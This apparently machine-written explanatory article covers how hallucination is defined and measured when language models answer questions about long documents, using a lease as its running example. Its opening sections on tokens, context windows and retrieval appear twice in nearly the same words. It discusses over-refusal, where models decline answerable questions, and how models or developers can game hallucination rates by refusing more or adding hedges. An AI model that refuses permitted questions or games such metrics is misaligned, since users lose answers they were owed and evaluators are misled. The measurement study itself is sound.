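# Measuring hallucination in question answering over long documents, and telling false answers from refusals

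## Answering questions from a long document

People often use a language model, a program that writes text piece by piece, to answer questions about a document such as a contract, medical file, novel or annual report. The user supplies the document's text, called the context, along with a question, and expects an answer based on that text rather than on what the model learned in training. Researchers call a claim in the answer a hallucination if the context does not support it, even if the claim is true.

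In an invented example, a tenant gives a model a long residential lease that sets the rent at $1,400 a month and has no rule about pets. The question "What is the monthly rent?" is answerable because the lease contains the answer. "Does the lease allow pets?" is unanswerable, and the right reply is that the lease does not say whether pets are allowed. A model might instead reply, falsely, that the lease allows one small dog for a $300 deposit, which sounds plausible because many leases have a similar clause.

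The terms "answerable" and "unanswerable" come from older tests of reading comprehension on short passages. According to the *SQuAD* page from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), SQuAD 2.0 combines more than 100,000 answerable questions about Wikipedia articles with more than 50,000 unanswerable ones that people wrote to look just like them. Tests on long documents use the same two kinds of question, and both are harder there than on short passages.

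### Tokens and the context window

Models process text in tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about 75 English words per 100 tokens. The number of tokens in a text depends on the model and the language.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can work with at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as opposed to the much larger body of text used in training, and includes the model's reply in the total. The document, instructions, question and answer must therefore all fit in the window together. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input may fill at most 922,000.

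| Tokens | English words | Pages | About as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 24,000 | 80 | a quarter of a novel |
| 128,000 | 96,000 | 320 | one novel |
| 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 2,500 | eight novels |

These conversions are rough. The word counts use OpenAI's rule, the page counts use Anthropic's estimate that 200,000 tokens hold about 500 pages, and the novel counts use the figure in Google's *Long context* of eight average English novels per million tokens. By Anthropic's estimate, a 200-page lease is about 80,000 tokens.

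Not long ago that lease would not have fitted, because developers often trained models on windows of 512 to 2,048 tokens. By November 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) described about a million tokens as the norm for leading models in *Recursive Sparse Attention*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, released that September, has a window of that size. A single document nearly always fits now, but the model may not make good use of what is on page 140.

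### The whole document, or passages from it

A user can put a whole document in a model's prompt or use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software cuts the document into passages, a search system ranks them by how well they match the question, and the model receives only the top few. Retrieval was once the only option for long documents because context windows were small. Google now recommends putting the whole document in the prompt for many uses, though the user then pays for every token of it with each question, less a discount if the provider caches the text.

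A test score means little until the tester has decided whether to judge answers against the retrieved passages or the whole document. Suppose the search system returns six passages from a lease but misses the rent clause, and the model replies that it cannot find the rent. That reply is correct for the passages the model received, but it is a failure for the lease as a whole, which is how the tenant, who never sees the passages, will judge it.

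The evidence on which method works better is mixed. *When Context Overwhelms* (2026) compared whole-document prompting, retrieval and a hybrid of the two on one model, K2-Think-v2. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles, retrieval had a slightly lower hallucination rate, 10.3% against 12.3%. On questions about whole stories, retrieval scored lower on F1, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, at 0.035 against 0.048. I would not rely on the story result, because overlap scores that close to zero probably reflect the model's wordy style more than its comprehension of the stories. On conversations that drew on several documents, hallucination rates were roughly 20–33% across all methods.

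## Answering questions from a long document

A language model is a program that writes text, and people often use one to answer questions about a document, such as a contract or a novel. The user supplies the document's text, called the context, along with a question, and expects an answer based on that text rather than on what the model learned in training. If the answer makes a claim that the context does not support, researchers call that claim a hallucination, even if it is true.

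Suppose a tenant gives a model a long residential lease that sets the rent at $1,400 a month and has no rule about pets. "What is the monthly rent?" is an answerable question because the context contains the answer. "Does the lease allow pets?" is unanswerable, and the right reply is that the lease doesn't mention pets. A model might instead reply that the tenant may keep one small dog for a $300 deposit, which sounds plausible because many leases have a clause like that.

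The two terms come from reading comprehension tests on short passages. One such test, SQuAD 2.0, combines more than 100,000 answerable questions about Wikipedia articles with more than 50,000 unanswerable ones that people wrote to look like them, according to *SQuAD*, a description of the test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Both kinds of question also arise with long documents, which make them harder.

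### Tokens and the context window

Models process text in tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. The number of tokens in a text depends on the model and the language.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can work with at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text the model was trained on, and counts the model's reply towards the total. The document, instructions, question and answer must therefore all fit in the window together. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which the input can fill at most 922,000.

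| Tokens | English words | Pages | About as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 24,000 | 80 | a quarter of a novel |
| 128,000 | 96,000 | 320 | one novel |
| 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 2,500 | eight novels |

These conversions are rough. The word counts use OpenAI's rule, the page counts use Anthropic's estimate that 200,000 tokens hold about 500 pages, and the novel counts use Google's *Long context*, which equates a million tokens with eight average English novels. By Anthropic's estimate, a 200-page lease is about 80,000 tokens.

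Until recently, that lease would not have fitted. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) noted in *Lost in the Middle* that developers often trained earlier models on windows of 512 to 2,048 tokens. By November 2026, *Recursive Sparse Attention* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) described about a million tokens as the state of the art, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, released that September, has a window of that size. A single document now nearly always fits, but the model may still not make good use of page 140.

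### The whole document, or passages from it

A developer can put a whole document in the prompt or use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, software splits the document into passages, a search system ranks them by how well they match the question, and the model receives only the top few. Retrieval was once the only practical option for long documents because models had small context windows. Google now encourages putting the whole document in the prompt, though the user then pays for every token of it with each question, at a discount if the provider caches the text.

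Judging answers against the retrieved passages measures something different from judging them against the whole document, so a score means little until the tester has chosen between them. Suppose a tenant asks what the rent is, and the search system returns six passages from the lease but misses the rent clause. If the model replies that it cannot find the rent, its reply is correct given those passages but a failure given the full lease. The tenant, who never sees the passages, will judge it a failure.

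The evidence is mixed on which method works better. *When Context Overwhelms* (2026) compared whole-document prompting, retrieval and a hybrid of the two on one model, K2-Think-v2. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, retrieval had a slightly lower hallucination rate, 10.3% against 12.3%. On questions about whole stories, retrieval scored lower on F1, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, at 0.035 against 0.048. This is weak evidence either way, because overlap scores that close to zero probably reflect the model's wordy style more than how well it understood the stories. On conversations that drew on several documents, the model hallucinated in roughly 20–33% of cases with every method.

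### Finding the evidence

The best-known test of long contexts is the needle in a haystack. A tester hides an out-of-place sentence, called the needle, in a long, unrelated text and asks the model to recover it. In an early version, the needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park, and the haystack was a collection of Paul Graham's essays. *LLM Context Length Testing*, a set of slides, gives results for a GPT-4 model at 15 text lengths from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, with the needle at 15 depths. Recall began to fall at the larger lengths when the needle was between 10% and 50% of the way through the text. *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes a repeat of the test with 60,000 to 120,000 tokens in which GPT-4 found the needle every time.

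Liu and colleagues had meanwhile tested the effect of position more carefully. They took 2,655 real Google queries and gave each model 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer, then moved that passage from the start of the prompt towards the end. Accuracy was high when the answer came first or last and low when it came in between. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 88.3% when it received only the passage with the answer and 56.1% when it received no passages and had to rely on memory. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, it scored lower than it had with no passages.

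The prompt complicates that comparison because it told the model to use only the search results provided. A model that overlooked the passage may therefore have declined to answer, whereas from memory it would have guessed and sometimes been right. Liu and colleagues counted a reply as accurate if it contained a correct answer, so their score doesn't show how much of the drop came from refusals and how much from wrong answers.

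Both findings concern models from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. Google now puts accuracy on a single needle at about 99%. The needle test was also easy. Chroma, a company that works on retrieval, calls it a simple lexical task, meaning that a model can succeed by matching words. The U-shaped pattern does not hold in every case either. Yan, in *Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems*, points to NovelQA, a set of questions about whole novels, where accuracy fell once the evidence lay beyond the 100,000-token mark. The 2023 result showed that models use the middle of a document badly, but *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) warns against cutting the middle out, since the answer may be there.

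Passages that resemble the answer also make a question harder, wherever the answer sits. A real lease contains many sums of money, such as a late fee, a parking charge, a deposit and perhaps last year's rent in an appendix, and each looks like an answer to a question about the rent. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) tested this by surrounding the passage that held the answer with nine others. Randomly chosen passages lowered the four models' scores by only two to three percentage points, leaving 64.0% of replies ideal. Passages close in meaning to the question lowered scores the most. Page count is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. A question about rent should be harder to answer when the rent clause is in two hundred pages of clauses about money than when it is in two hundred pages of Paul Graham's essays.

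Some answers are also spread across several parts of the document. If the tenant asks what the first year will cost in total, the model has to find the rent, the parking charge and the deposit in different clauses and add them up. If it misses one, it gives a definite but wrong figure, and nothing in the reply shows the omission. Google acknowledges that its models are less accurate when they have to find several facts, or "needles", than when they have to find one. It suggests that a user who wants 100 facts at 99% accuracy would probably need to send 100 separate requests. Newer tests include this difficulty. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), for example, uses questions that a model can answer only by combining two facts from independently chosen places in the text.

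*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) combines several of these difficulties in a set of 13 synthetic tasks that includes decoy needles, chains of references to follow and words to count. It tested 17 models at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Nearly all the models scored almost perfectly on the plain needle test, but only half performed acceptably on the full set at 32,000 tokens, a length they all claimed to support. As the context grew, several models also relied more on what they had learned in training. This is worrying for anyone asking about a particular lease, because a made-up pet deposit would come from what the model knows about leases in general.

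### Showing that something is missing

A reader can answer the rent question from one sentence of the lease, but has to read the whole lease to establish that it has no rule on pets. A keyword search isn't enough, because the rule might use the word "animals" or be in a set of house rules at the back. At two minutes a page, reading 200 pages takes more than six and a half hours. The person who grades the model's reply has to do the same reading, as does whoever wrote the question and marked it unanswerable.

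Yan writes that a test set could, depending on its purpose, include questions the document cannot answer, such as one about the penalty for trademark infringement when the document is a residential lease. That question is easy to decline because no lease would cover it. The pet question is harder because most readers would expect to find an answer, and nearby clauses on noise or damage look relevant. The legal study found a similar gap. Its models correctly declined 95.0% of the time when the context was random text, but 81.9% on average across all five kinds of context that lacked the answer, so they must have declined less often, on average, with the other four kinds.

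Testers can avoid much of the labour by building the document themselves. They know which facts it contains because they planted them, and with some care they can also know which facts it lacks. This is a large part of the appeal of synthetic tests and explains why so many long-context scores come from artificial material.

### How long-context tests score a reply

*HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), a public leaderboard from Stanford, shows how scoring is typically done. It uses five tasks from existing tests and gives each model 100 inputs per task. No input is longer than 128,000 tokens, measured by counting words rather than any model's own tokens.

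| Task | What the model has to do | What earns credit | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER SQuAD | Answer from one passage among many | The reference answer appears in the reply | 0.88 |
| RULER HotPotQA | Answer by combining passages | The reference answer appears in the reply | 0.70 |
| ∞Bench En.MC | Pick an option about a novel's plot | The letter matches exactly | 0.97 |
| ∞Bench En.Sum | Summarise a novel | Word overlap with a reference summary | 0.176 |
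| OpenAI-MRCR | Reproduce one of several similar texts from a long conversation | Similarity to the original, or zero if a required prefix is missing | 0.256 |

The scores are for models from early 2025 and won't be updated with newer models, because HELM's leaderboards have taken no new evaluations since June 1, 2026, under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. The method is still current, however. Wang and colleagues report RULER scores at lengths up to 2 million tokens.

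String matching is still used because it takes little computation and needs no judgement, but it is crude. One sample question in HELM asks in what century important developments in classical music took place in Normandy. The reference answer is "11th", so a reply of "the eleventh century" would not match. A reply to the lease question that offered both $1,400 and $1,600 could earn full credit because it contains the right figure. Stricter matching can reject correct answers. In *When Context Overwhelms*, the exact-match score was 0.0 in every condition because the model added explanation to its answers.

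The larger problem is that accuracy scores false answers and refusals the same. If a model is asked for the rent in a lease, a wrong figure such as "$1,600" scores zero, and so do "I can't find the rent in this lease" and a blank reply. The best model on RULER SQuAD, GPT-4.1, scored 0.88, so 12 out of 100 replies lacked the reference answer. If all 12 were false answers, a user would have been misled 12 times. If all 12 were admissions that the model could not find the passage, the user would not have been misled and would have known to check the document. The score would be 0.88 either way. To tell these cases apart, a reader would have to sort the replies by hand, which is possible because HELM publishes all of them.

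Some tests go further and discourage models from declining to answer. Hsieh and colleagues added the opening words of an answer to each prompt to stop models from refusing, and HELM's version of the question-answering tasks includes the instruction "Only give me the answer and do not output any other words." That is reasonable for measuring whether a model can find a passage. But RULER also always inserts a paragraph containing the answer, so none of SQuAD 2.0's 50,000 unanswerable questions can appear as unanswerable in the long-context task. The other HELM tasks also have no questions like the pet question, where the document doesn't contain the answer. A model could therefore invent a pet rule for every lease without one and lose no points on any of the five tasks.

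## What counts as a hallucination, a refusal and a non-answer

Researchers use "hallucination" for claims that the context does not support and also for claims that are false in the world. Some definitions include both senses. *HAD* (2025), which presents models for detecting hallucinations, uses the word for output that is "factually incorrect or not faithful to the provided context". The lease example shows how a claim can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other.

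| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| The lease supports it | "The rent is $1,400", and the tenant pays $1,400 | "The rent is $1,400", but the landlord has since raised it to $1,450 |
| The lease does not support it | "You may keep a small dog", and the landlord does allow one | "You may keep a small dog", but the landlord allows no animals |

A grader who checks replies against the lease will fault both replies about the dog, while one who checks them against the world will fault only the false one, along with the outdated rent. For questions about a document, the document is the natural standard, because the tenant asked about it and the grader can check it without contacting the landlord.

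*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the choice of standard determines whether an answer counts as a hallucination. A model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general knowledge might not, because it is true. The paper argues that every definition assumes a reference world that determines what is true, a view of that world that the model can see, and a policy for handling conflicts between sources. Most tests leave at least some of this unstated.

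In their own definition, they split a reply into claims and mark each one true, false or unknown. The reply hallucinates if at least one claim is false. Unknown claims don't count, which causes a problem with the pet question. "The lease allows one small dog" is a claim about the lease, and it is false because no clause allows one. "You may keep one small dog" is a claim about the flat, which the lease neither confirms nor rules out, so it is marked unknown. A tenant would take the two sentences to mean the same thing. A tester can avoid this inconsistency by treating the document as a complete account, so that anything missing from it counts as false.

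### Contradicting the document and adding to it

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, called a hallucination intrinsic if it misused the source article's own material and extrinsic if it brought in material from elsewhere. Most later work has kept this distinction in some form. They took 500 BBC articles, each with four machine-written summaries and the journalist's own opening sentence, and had three people mark every stretch of words that the article did not support. One article was about Zac Goldsmith's run for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. A summary that called Khan a former mayor contained an intrinsic hallucination. Renaming Goldsmith "Nigel" was extrinsic, and so was correctly mentioning the year 2016, which the article did not give.

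The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) kept the two words but changed the test. In the survey, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is something the source can neither confirm nor contradict. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, moved the line again. They call output intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input, whether it contradicts the input or simply has no support there, and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data. Applied to the lease, the three schemes give different labels to the same mistakes:

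| Mistake | Maynez and colleagues | The 2022 survey | HalluLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the late fee as the parking charge | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
| Gives the rent as $1,600, a figure found nowhere in the lease | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
| Invents a $300 pet deposit | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |

The last label is debatable, because HalluLens also keeps the survey's remark that the input can neither support nor refute extrinsic content. Its new tests make the intended meaning clearer, because they supply no document and ask, for example, about an animal that does not exist. A good score on them is therefore little evidence of how well a model reads a lease, even though an invented pet deposit is "extrinsic" in the older sense.

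HalluLens also separates hallucination from what it calls factuality. If a model with training data up to September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date, but Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination because it matches the training data. If a document says the 2024 Games took place on Mars and the user asks where they took place according to the document, a model that answers "Paris" is hallucinating because it contradicts the document, even though the answer is factually correct.

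The labels are so unsettled that it is safer to write "contradicts the document" or "adds to it". Tests of question answering can also divide errors by whether the question is answerable, counting a wrong answer to an answerable question as a misreading and a specific answer to an unanswerable one as a fabrication.

### Disputed cases

People often add true facts that the source document doesn't contain. By the definition in Maynez and colleagues, 76.9% of the journalists' own summary sentences contained a hallucination, compared with 73.1% for the best machine, largely because reporters put in background they know. The paper concludes that such additions are acceptable when they are true, and FaithBench, a later set of human-labelled summaries, labels harmless ones "benign". But a reader can't tell the true additions from the false ones. All three annotators judged only about one in nine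 of the best system's summaries with hallucinations to be true. That share is probably higher now, because current models know far more than those of 2020, which makes the additions more useful but also easier to trust when they are wrong. For a lease, it seems right to count even true additions as hallucinations, because a tenant who claims a permission needs a clause to show the landlord. A grader can still record separately whether the claim was true.

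Claims that a document implies but doesn't state are harder to classify. Maynez and colleagues exempt paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document, so a rent of $16,800 a year is fine if the lease sets $1,400 a month. But they count it as a hallucination if a journalist writes "President Obama" when the article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting them. The reason for this strictness is that almost any claim follows from a document if you add enough outside premises. For example, if you assume that leases list everything they forbid, you can conclude that a lease with no rule about pets allows them. One workable test is whether someone who accepts every sentence of the document, and uses only knowledge of the language and arithmetic, would have to accept the claim. "No dogs" passes this test if the lease says "no animals", but the conclusion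 about pets fails because it depends on the added assumption about leases.

A model may also take a real fact from the wrong place. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions from 245 Korean policy reports. Asked for the city of Cheongju's 2024 budget for an on-demand bus service, it replied that the material did not state the figure, then gave subsidies for ordinary buses in 2019 and 2020. This is arguably poor reading rather than hallucination, but only because the subsidies are in the reports and the reply labels them correctly. If it had offered the 2019 sum as the 2024 budget, the claim would have had no support. The study's grading rules give a value from the wrong year zero even when the number appears in a source.

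Such mix-ups may be about as common as invention. In a rough audit of 195 claims from 20 of the system's answers, 10% contradicted a passage the system had retrieved, mostly because it misread table cells or misattributed figures, and 8% did not come from any retrieved passage. A grader who only searches the context for the number will miss the mix-ups.

A document can also contradict itself. Suppose clause 4 of the lease sets the rent at $1,400 and a schedule at the back lists $1,450. A test that only checks whether the document supports the answer would pass either figure, but a reply that gives only one hides the conflict from the tenant. *RefusalBench* (2025) treats contradictory context as a reason to refuse, though a reply that reports both figures would help the tenant more than a bare refusal.

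A typing error that makes the rent $14,000 is a different problem. The argument for repeating the figure is that the user asked what the document contains, and a model that silently corrects mistakes will sometimes "correct" an unusual term that is genuine. FaithEval, a test built on altered passages, depends on models following the text they get. The argument against is that a plainly false figure helps nobody. Bang and colleagues leave the decision to the application, where either faithfulness to the text or accuracy may matter more. A model can also give the figure and add that it looks like an error.

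The last dispute is about right answers that rest on unsupported reasoning. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied small models that write out their reasoning before they answer. On questions about news articles, a judge model rated 67.4% of one model's final answers as faithful to the article, but only 6% of its chains of reasoning were free of unsupported sentences. Much of that reasoning was filler, but even when judged only on the steps that mattered most to the answer, just 39.1% of chains were free of unsupported sentences.

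To test whether faulty reasoning matters when the answer is right, they had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the faulty steps in such cases. The tested model gave unfaithful answers 59.5% of the time. This rate is on the high side because they generated five questions per case and kept the one the model failed most often. It still shows that the faulty steps were often real misunderstandings of the article.

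For someone training a model, the reasoning should be graded separately. For a tenant who sees only "$1,400", the answer is correct and the lease supports it, so calling it a hallucination would make the term too broad. If the software shows the reasoning as an explanation, the claims in that reasoning are part of the reply, and the grader should check them too.

### Sorting the replies

Once the grader has settled these cases, the replies themselves fall into nine kinds.

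| Kind of reply | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The question is answerable, and the reply answers it fully with claims the context supports | "$1,400 a month" |
| Misreading | The question is answerable, and the reply commits to a wrong answer | "$1,600 a month" |
| Fabrication | The question is unanswerable, and the reply gives a specific answer | "One small dog, with a $300 deposit" |
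| Correct abstention | The question is unanswerable, and the reply declines without offering a substitute | "The lease has no rule about pets" |
| Over-refusal | The question is answerable, and the reply declines | "I can't find the rent in this lease" |
| Hedged answer | The reply gives an answer and also expresses doubt or admits that evidence is missing | "It doesn't say, but a small dog is probably fine" |
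| Partial answer | The reply gets some required parts right and leaves others out | The first year's rent and deposit, without the parking charge |
| Vague answer | The reply is on the subject but too general to check | "The rent is a regular payment to the landlord" |
| Empty or cut-off reply | The reply contains no usable final answer | A blank, or reasoning that stops mid-sentence |

Small changes in the question can move a reply from one row to another. If a lease never mentions pets, "no" is a correct answer to "Does the lease mention pets?" but a fabrication in reply to "Does the lease allow pets?", which the lease doesn't answer. If the tenant asks how large the pet deposit is, the best reply is that the lease doesn't have one. RefusalBench counts that kind of correction as a refusal, with a separate code for false premises. HalluLens, whose questions are all meant to be valid, instructs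 its judge model not to count an attempt to correct the question as a refusal.

Hedged answers cause the most disagreement. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, calls a reply such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." a partial abstention. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, define abstention to include replies that communicate uncertainty or caveats. But *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a test of questions about a robot's surroundings, tells its judge that "Most likely red" is not an abstention. So "it doesn't say, but it is probably X" can count as a refusal in one test and an answer in another.

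Khoeurn and colleagues put ten unanswerable questions to their system, and in one run it hedged on nine and answered one outright. Its abstention rate in that run was 90% if hedges count as abstentions and zero if they count as answers. A simpler system declined all ten, but it also declined 18 of the 90 answerable questions. To show these differences, they coded clean refusals, hedges and answers separately, using key phrases and length. A reply with the phrase for "cannot be confirmed" was a clean refusal if it ran to fewer than 400 characters and a hedge if it was longer. The rule matched human reviewers' judgments of whether a reply was a refusal in 67 of 80 cases, compared with 45 of 80 for a judge model's yes-or-no verdict. However, no person checked the distinction between hedges and answers, and the rule would misclassify a long-winded refusal as a hedge.

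A more reliable way to sort hedges is to remove the words of doubt and check whether the document supports the claims that remain. "It doesn't say, but a small dog is probably fine" leaves a specific permission that the lease does not support, so it is a fabrication despite the warning. "The lease has no rule about pets, though clause 9 makes you liable for damage" leaves only supported claims if clause 9 is real, so it is an abstention with useful information added. The Cheongju reply is closer to the second example, although a hurried reader could mistake the 2019 subsidy for the answer. The reviewers' instructions also did not count giving a figure from a neighbouring year as declining.

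Graders can also go wrong by looking for the wrong words. One grader in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of how models respond to stated scoring rules, is a simple program that searches the first sentence of a reply for phrases such as "I don't know", "not sure" and "cannot answer". If used on questions about a lease, it would miss "The lease has no rule about pets", which is the ideal reply when that is true.

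The classification of a partial answer depends on whether it states what is missing. "Rent comes to $16,800; I couldn't find the parking charge" is incomplete but honest. "The first year will cost $16,800" leaves out the same charge but presents the result as a total, so it is a misreading. *Composition Collapse* (2026), which tests whether models can combine facts, scores any answer that omits a required part as incorrect, so it would mark both replies incorrect. Khoeurn and colleagues score completeness separately from correctness.

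Vague answers get even less consistent treatment. The grading prompt in *Abstain-R1* (2026) marks both explicit refusals and answers "too vague to be judged correct" as incorrect. HalluLens has its judge label some answers "unverifiable" and counts them as hallucinations, on the grounds that its questions do have answers. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of personalised AI, found that its scoring guide gave credit to replies like "Are you asking about X or Y?" even though they answered nothing. A vague reply is hard to call a hallucination because it asserts nothing the document could contradict. It also isn't an abstention, because it never tells the user that the answer is missing, so counting it as either one distorts the results.

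Papers score empty and cut-off replies differently, and the choice can inflate a model's results. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* counts a reply as an abstention if it hits the length limit before the model has finished reasoning. *CRAG* (2024), a benchmark for retrieval systems, puts empty output in the same "missing" group as "I don't know" and requests for clarification, but counts irrelevant replies as incorrect. *Composition Collapse* scores a reply with no extractable answer as wrong. If the question is unanswerable, treating an empty or cut-off reply as an abstention turns a technical failure into the right response, and a model that often hits the length limit will look cautious. Counting unfinished replies separately avoids this and takes almost no extra work.

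### Whether confidence belongs in the definition

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that only confident errors should count as hallucinations because, unlike errors expressed with doubt, they give the reader no warning to check the answer. In their audit of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

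They also found a practical problem with mixing the two. Seven detection methods based on uncertainty gave their highest average hallucination scores to replies that already expressed doubt. A developer could therefore report good results for a detector that mostly catches errors readers would have noticed anyway.

In another experiment, they asked two models factual questions from memory in several wordings and sorted the questions the models got wrong. At first, 36% of these drew a confident wrong answer under every wording, and 2% went into the group for expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know", the shares became 4% and 32%. But a question went into the uncertainty group if the model never got it right and expressed doubt under at least one wording, even if its reply to the original question was confidently false. The drop to 4%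 is therefore weak evidence that confident errors are easy to remove, because users could still see many of them.

If confidence were part of the definition, "the pet deposit is probably $300" would no longer be a hallucination. A developer could lower a model's hallucination rate by prompting it to add "probably" to everything, without correcting any facts. Graders would also have to judge tone, and the tests above define a hedge differently. Liu, Gangal and colleagues suggest treating "X is likely true" as a separate claim from "X is true", but their framework can check such a claim only if the model gives a number, such as 70%, and few replies about a lease will contain one.

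The simplest approach is to count a claim as a hallucination if the document doesn't support it, and to label its tone separately as confident or hedged. "One small dog, with a $300 deposit" and "probably one small dog" then both count as unsupported but are reported separately, so a reader who prefers the narrower definition of Kim and colleagues can exclude the hedged claims.

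## How rates and scoring rules treat a refusal

Once a grader has labelled every reply, the tester has to turn the labels into a score, and which model looks safer can depend on the formula. Suppose a tester puts 100 questions about leases to two models. The leases contain the answers to 80 of the questions but not to the other 20. For simplicity, every reply is either a definite answer or a clean refusal.

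| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right | 64 | 40 |
| Answerable, wrong | 12 | 4 |
| Answerable, declined | 4 | 36 |
| Unanswerable, fabricated | 8 | 2 |
| Unanswerable, declined | 12 | 18 |

Model A hallucinated 20 times and Model B 6 times. But Model B declined 36 questions that the lease answers, so a tenant would often have to look up the answer themselves.

### One name for several rates

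Researchers use "hallucination rate" for at least five different fractions. The last two rows of this table measure how much a model answers, which readers need to know to interpret the other rows.

| Rate | Numerator | Denominator | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations per question | Misreadings and fabrications | All questions | 20/100 = 20% | 6/100 = 6% |
| Error rate on attempts | Misreadings and fabrications | Attempted answers | 20/84 = 23.8% | 6/46 = 13.0% |
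| Fabrication rate | Fabrications | Unanswerable questions | 8/20 = 40% | 2/20 = 10% |
| Misreading rate | Misreadings | Answerable questions | 12/80 = 15% | 4/80 = 5% |
| Errors per question not answered correctly | Misreadings | Answerable questions without a right answer | 12/16 = 75% | 4/40 = 10% |
| Answer rate | Attempted answers | All questions | 84/100 = 84% | 46/100 = 46% |
| Over-refusal rate | Over-refusals | Answerable questions | 4/80 = 5% | 36/80 = 45% |

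A developer could truthfully report Model A's hallucination rate as anything from 15% to 75%. Long answers add another possible denominator because each can contain many claims. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of hallucinated claims by the number of claims its judge model could extract and verify.

Hallucinations per question is the easiest rate to understand, because it is the chance that a user's next question gets a false answer. But it depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. If half the questions had been unanswerable and Model A's behavior on each kind had stayed the same, its rate would have been 27.5%. The fabrication and misreading rates don't have this problem, because each covers only one kind of question.

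The 75% figure uses the formula from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a closed-book test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis in which the model answers from memory, without a document. The formula divides the number of incorrect answers by the number of replies that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. Artificial Analysis presents the result as a measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining or saying that it doesn't know.

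This rate can be alarmingly high even for a very good model. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the current leaderboard, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Dividing that by the 21% it did not get right gives a hallucination rate of about 57%, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, the lowest on the leaderboard. Someone who read 57% as the share of wrong answers would overestimate Fable's errors almost fivefold.

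Under this formula, a model's rate can also get worse when it answers a question correctly instead of declining it. If Model A had correctly answered one of the four answerable questions it declined, its 12 errors would have been divided by 15 questions instead of 16, and its rate would have risen from 75% to 80%.

Small models can do well on this measure by declining to answer. LFM3-1.7B, which by its name has only 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, 8%. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B. A model that small cannot store many expert-level facts, and its 1% rate means that it declined or only partly answered 99% of the questions it did not get right.

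A model with a low hallucination rate can be wrong more often than it is right. In *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%. Those figures imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, but the paper still lists it among the models with "higher reliability".

### Answering less without knowing more

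Model C is Model A with half of its answers, chosen at random, replaced by refusals. On average it gives 32 right answers, 6 misreadings and 4 fabrications, and declines the other 58 questions.

Model C's hallucinations per question fall from 20% to 10%, and its fabrication rate falls from 40% to 20%. The Artificial Analysis rate falls further, from 75% to 12.5%, because the refusals both halve the errors and increase the denominator. Yet Model C reads leases no better than Model A and cannot identify which of its answers are doubtful. The only hallucination rate that does not change is the error rate on attempts, at 10/42, or 23.8%.

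The rates are linked by a simple identity, which Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, gives in nearly these terms:

hallucinations per question = answer rate × error rate on attempts

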